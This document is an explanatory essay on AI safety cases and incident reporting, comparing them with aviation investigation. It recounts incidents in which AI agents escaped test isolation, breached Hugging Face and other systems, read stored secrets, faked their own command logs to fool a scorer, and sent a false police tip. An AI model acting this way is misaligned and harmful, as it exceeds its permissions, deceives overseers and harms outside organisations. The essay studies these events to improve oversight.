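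Safety cases can also grow too large for anyone to check. A nuclear plant's safety case can run to thousands of pages, and a reviewer who samples a few of them may miss a bad assumption. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Frequent updates make the problem worse for AI, because a model may be replaced before its review is finished. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They would automate the checks on parts that change quickly and save detailed human review for things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes decisions.

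There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Kroll and colleagues count audits and documentation that focus on the model among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They want auditors to examine the whole company, and they warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". But nobody has yet shown that company-wide audits prevent more accidents.

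Finally, the company that writes the safety case usually wants to release the product. The usual reply is that the company also knows the system best, and might feel less responsible for its safety if a regulator wrote the case. Prescribed processes do not avoid this conflict of interest either. The FAA, for example, had delegated much of the work of approving the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Who writes the case matters less than whether someone with no stake in the release can see the evidence and refuse to approve it. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, making people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and preventing companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At the furniture company, the agent makes work easier for the same engineer who writes its safety case. The owner could pay an outside engineer to spend a day trying to change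 customers' addresses without setting off an alert, and give the agent access to live data only after that engineer fails.

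## Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents

Once the furniture company lets its agent work on live data, events can prove its safety case wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes counting an event as an incident if it weakens any claim in a developer's written case that its system does not threaten national security. Under a similar rule, the furniture company would have an incident if someone found a forgotten login that still opened the backups, even if the agent had never used it. But the company will learn from the discovery only if someone reports it, finds out how the login survived and fixes the cause.

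### The aviation model

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that Altman named two US agencies, the FAA and the NTSB, as models for learning from accidents. The NTSB investigates accidents but has no power to make rules or punish anyone. Since 1975 it has been fully independent of the transport department, so it can criticise the FAA. Manufacturers and airlines lend experts to help establish the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis. Under the international rules in Annex 13, investigations are for preventing accidents, not assigning blame. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

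Aviation set up a separate system for near misses after a 1974 crash. That year, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

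Near misses can provide evidence much sooner than accidents. The furniture company's agent has a 2% chance per year of destroying the live data, so the company could wait 50 years for a single accident. If the database blocks 99 attempts for each one that succeeds, the engineer will see about two blocked attempts a year.

Investigators also need recordings, which are easy to lose. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the evidence. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. The FAA has to answer the NTSB's recommendations but does not have to accept them, and Congress had to pass a law in 2024 to make the longer recorders compulsory.

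A bigger weakness of international investigations is that many final reports go unpublished. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) quotes the safety director of the airline association IATA, who says that only about half of the accidents investigated under Annex 13 lead to a published final report. These reports are generally due within a year, but China has not yet published one on the 2022 China Eastern crash. Countries usually blame a shortage of qualified investigators. Some cases are also politically sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. AI companies that promise to investigate themselves may face similar pressures, and no treaty obliges them to publish.

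### The Hugging Face breach

The most thoroughly investigated AI incident so far is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

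Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal the test answers as many people had assumed. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had found it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check their method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

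The test contributed to this behaviour. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task had no acceptable way to stop, which engineers would call a missing safe state. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings, and that agents adopted goals from one another.

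Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

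### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI led the main investigation, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, carried out the independent investigation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The table compares their position with that of the NTSB after an air crash.

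| | NTSB | METR and Redwood investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, about events from 26 June to 13 July |
| Evidence | Legal power to demand records and testimony | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share; no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Final text | The NTSB decides | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Managers' decisions | Included | Excluded |
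| Repairs | The NTSB makes recommendations | OpenAI's planned repairs were excluded |

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, which would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices. The model had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

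In about 7% of the records, an agent had also faked parts of the log of its own commands, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. Aviation offers little guidance on this problem because aircraft don't alter their own flight recorders. AI developers need to store logs where the agents cannot reach them.

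The investigation did not establish whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Another critic, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. For a safety engineer, that may be the most serious omission. The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash was useful largely because it examined what managers knew and how they supervised the operators.

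On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued that a report OpenAI could edit should not be called independent, and wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved inadequate. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions except what the report notes. The investigation's narrow scope therefore seems a bigger problem than the editing, because that scope kept the team from studying why OpenAI's barriers and staff had failed to stop the agents.

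### The response, step by step

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA divides incident response into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, a developer should run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of event, automating the response where possible. The next table compares the later stages with OpenAI's actions. The guidance did not exist when OpenAI acted, so the comparison shows where it might have helped, not whether OpenAI broke any rules.

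| Step | Aim | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and protect the monitors | Staff saw warning signs in May and June; in July, agents obtained passwords belonging to a monitoring tool |
| Preserve evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did | OpenAI kept the data from a compromised server; many agent records had small gaps |
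| Shut down | Stop the unwanted activity | On-call staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June; they began stopping it on 19 July |
| Verify containment | Check and strengthen controls before agents resume | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July |
| Notify | Tell the people affected and the government | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection |
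| Publish | Share what others can learn from | OpenAI made a first statement on 21 July and published a full report on 26 August |

The times in OpenAI's technical report show the harm a slow shutdown can allow. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. An automatic pause, like the one in the furniture company's time budget, might have kept the agents from reading the secrets. It would also have interrupted legitimate tests whenever the alert was false, but restarting a test is usually much easier than replacing hundreds of passwords.

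The failure to verify containment had even worse consequences. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. Three early attempts to reach the internet then failed, which could easily have looked like proof that the repair had worked. Even if the attempts had been random, three failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. The agents were also looking for new routes, so blocking the old ones was weak evidence of containment. Having a separate team try to get out before testing resumed would have been a better check.

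OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which events staff must escalate and who can order a pause. It also reports that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran this check after it knew what to look for.

### Late discoveries and late disclosures

A company can be slow to discover an incident or slow to report it, and the two delays need different remedies. Anthropic's model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before discovery, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. Better monitoring would have helped as long as the logs still existed, but a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left from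 July to examine by late September.

In the Australian case, Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government. It then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation was complete. Early reports will contain mistakes, but the owner of a breached system needs to be told quickly, even if nobody yet knows the cause, because it may have to change passwords.

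Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Outside tests make it less clear who should report an incident, because the laboratory may see it first while the developer knows more about the model. A contract for such tests should therefore name the person who will contact the victims.

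### Reporting duties and deadlines

US federal law does not clearly require AI companies to report agents that break out of their controls. The main rules and demands are as follows.

| Source | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
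| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU, code of practice | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies to companies that sign |
| White House task force | Immediately | A demand, with the reporting process still being designed |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the connection, so it could probably have met any of these deadlines. But California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for reporting, and lawyers disagree about whether it met the EU's. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the EU's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. Shorter deadlines would not have changed whether California's or the EU's rules applied.

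A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company little reason to look for incidents. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum standard of monitoring and asking companies how long each incident went unnoticed.

### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations to legislators:

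1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

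The first two would probably have required OpenAI to report the compromise of its internal service on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. A regulator could then have asked why OpenAI was ready to resume testing. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. The sixth and seventh resemble NASA's confidential reports and the NTSB's recommendations. METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

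Wider reporting duties could overload regulators. Suppose a vendor's agents do a million tasks a day, and software blocks an agent from exceeding its permissions in one task in 10,000. If each block counts as a near miss, the vendor would have to report 36,500 a year. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares this with a company's cybersecurity team, which wastes time if it defines incidents too broadly and misses attacks if it defines them too narrowly. A complicated definition also delays the response while people decide whether it applies.

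Companies also have legal reasons to avoid candour. Hoefer points out that a good report states what failed and when staff knew about it, and a prosecutor or an injured customer would want the same information. After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. If every report can become evidence in court, lawyers may advise engineers to write less down. But complete protection from legal action would be unfair to victims. The FAA compromises by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but not those who commit crimes or cause accidents.

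Publishing too much can also help attackers, especially before other companies have fixed the same weakness. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but not a strong one for hiding that an incident happened.

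These objections apply mainly to reporting systems that treat every event alike. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. AI developers could sensibly be required to report promptly any event in which an agent gets past a barrier, and to report yearly totals of the attempts that barriers stop. Employees could report anything else in confidence to a body that cannot punish them.

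### What incident databases can and cannot show

Incident databases help engineers find out what can go wrong. An engineer at the furniture company could read about the Replit and PocketOS deletions and check whether the same sequence of events could happen there. Several similar cases may also reveal a common weakness, such as backups that an agent can delete.

They are much less useful for measuring risk. CSET (2025) notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news reports and other public sources. Journalists are more likely to cover a striking failure at a famous company than a biased score that slightly harms thousands of people. The databases also lack a count of how often people used each system, so nobody can turn their totals into failure rates. The number of reports depends on four things:

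reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

Suppose people use a system a million times in its first year and it fails once in 10,000 uses. If someone notices and reports 10% of those 100 failures, the incident database gains ten entries. The next year there are four million uses, the failure rate halves and people report 15% of failures. That year produces 200 failures and 30 new entries. The number of reports has tripled even though each use is half as likely to fail.

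For the same reason, the databases cannot show which developer is safest. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds, as Anthropic did with the visa forms, may have more entries than one that never looks. Aviation can calculate accident rates because airlines record their flights and flying hours. AI developers could similarly publish the number of tasks their agents complete, broken down by the kind of access the agents had, because working on a live database carries very different risks from working on a test copy.

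### Why organisations fail to act on what they know

Better reporting will not help if the people who receive the reports do not act on them. Kroll and colleagues argue that many disasters came from hazards that people inside the organisation already knew about, and describe several reasons for the failure to act.

Constant rush can lead to accidents, because managers often cut safety work to make up time when a project falls behind. At Chernobyl, the authorities delayed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying power to factories with quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressure in AI companies that race to release models before their competitors.

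Another obstacle to learning from incidents is a culture that discourages bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could cause heavy losses. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. A company can do much the same by making an AI test easier after a model fails it.

People can also get used to warning signs, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the *normalization of deviance*. NASA had seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets on flights before the *Challenger* space shuttle broke apart in 1986. Because those flights had ended safely, the damage came to seem acceptable. Engineers warned against launching in the cold, but they did not have the power to stop the launch.

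OpenAI's missed warnings look similar. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to agents in the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Nobody has published their reasons, so it is too early to say that they had got used to such behaviour. In a test where agents were meant to break into software, signs of an attempted break-in may simply have looked normal. The leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

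Kroll and colleagues warn that appointing an official critic is not enough. In experiments, a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues regarded the objections as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think it matters more whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a particular concern will decide the outcome. OpenAI's planned escalation rules could meet this condition if they require a pause, but not if they only require another meeting.

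The evidence for these explanations has the same gap as an incident database, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly. Many organisations rush or ignore warnings without having a disaster, so the examples cannot show how much each habit raises the risk. They are still useful for deciding what to check, and agreeing on a stopping rule in advance takes very little effort.

The furniture company could adopt such a rule before the spring sale. If the agent tried to reach live data outside an approved task, the database would suspend the agent's login. Only the owner could restore it, after reading the engineer's written explanation of the cause. The owner should also decide now how many days of delayed website changes the company can accept, because that will be much harder to judge fairly during the sale.
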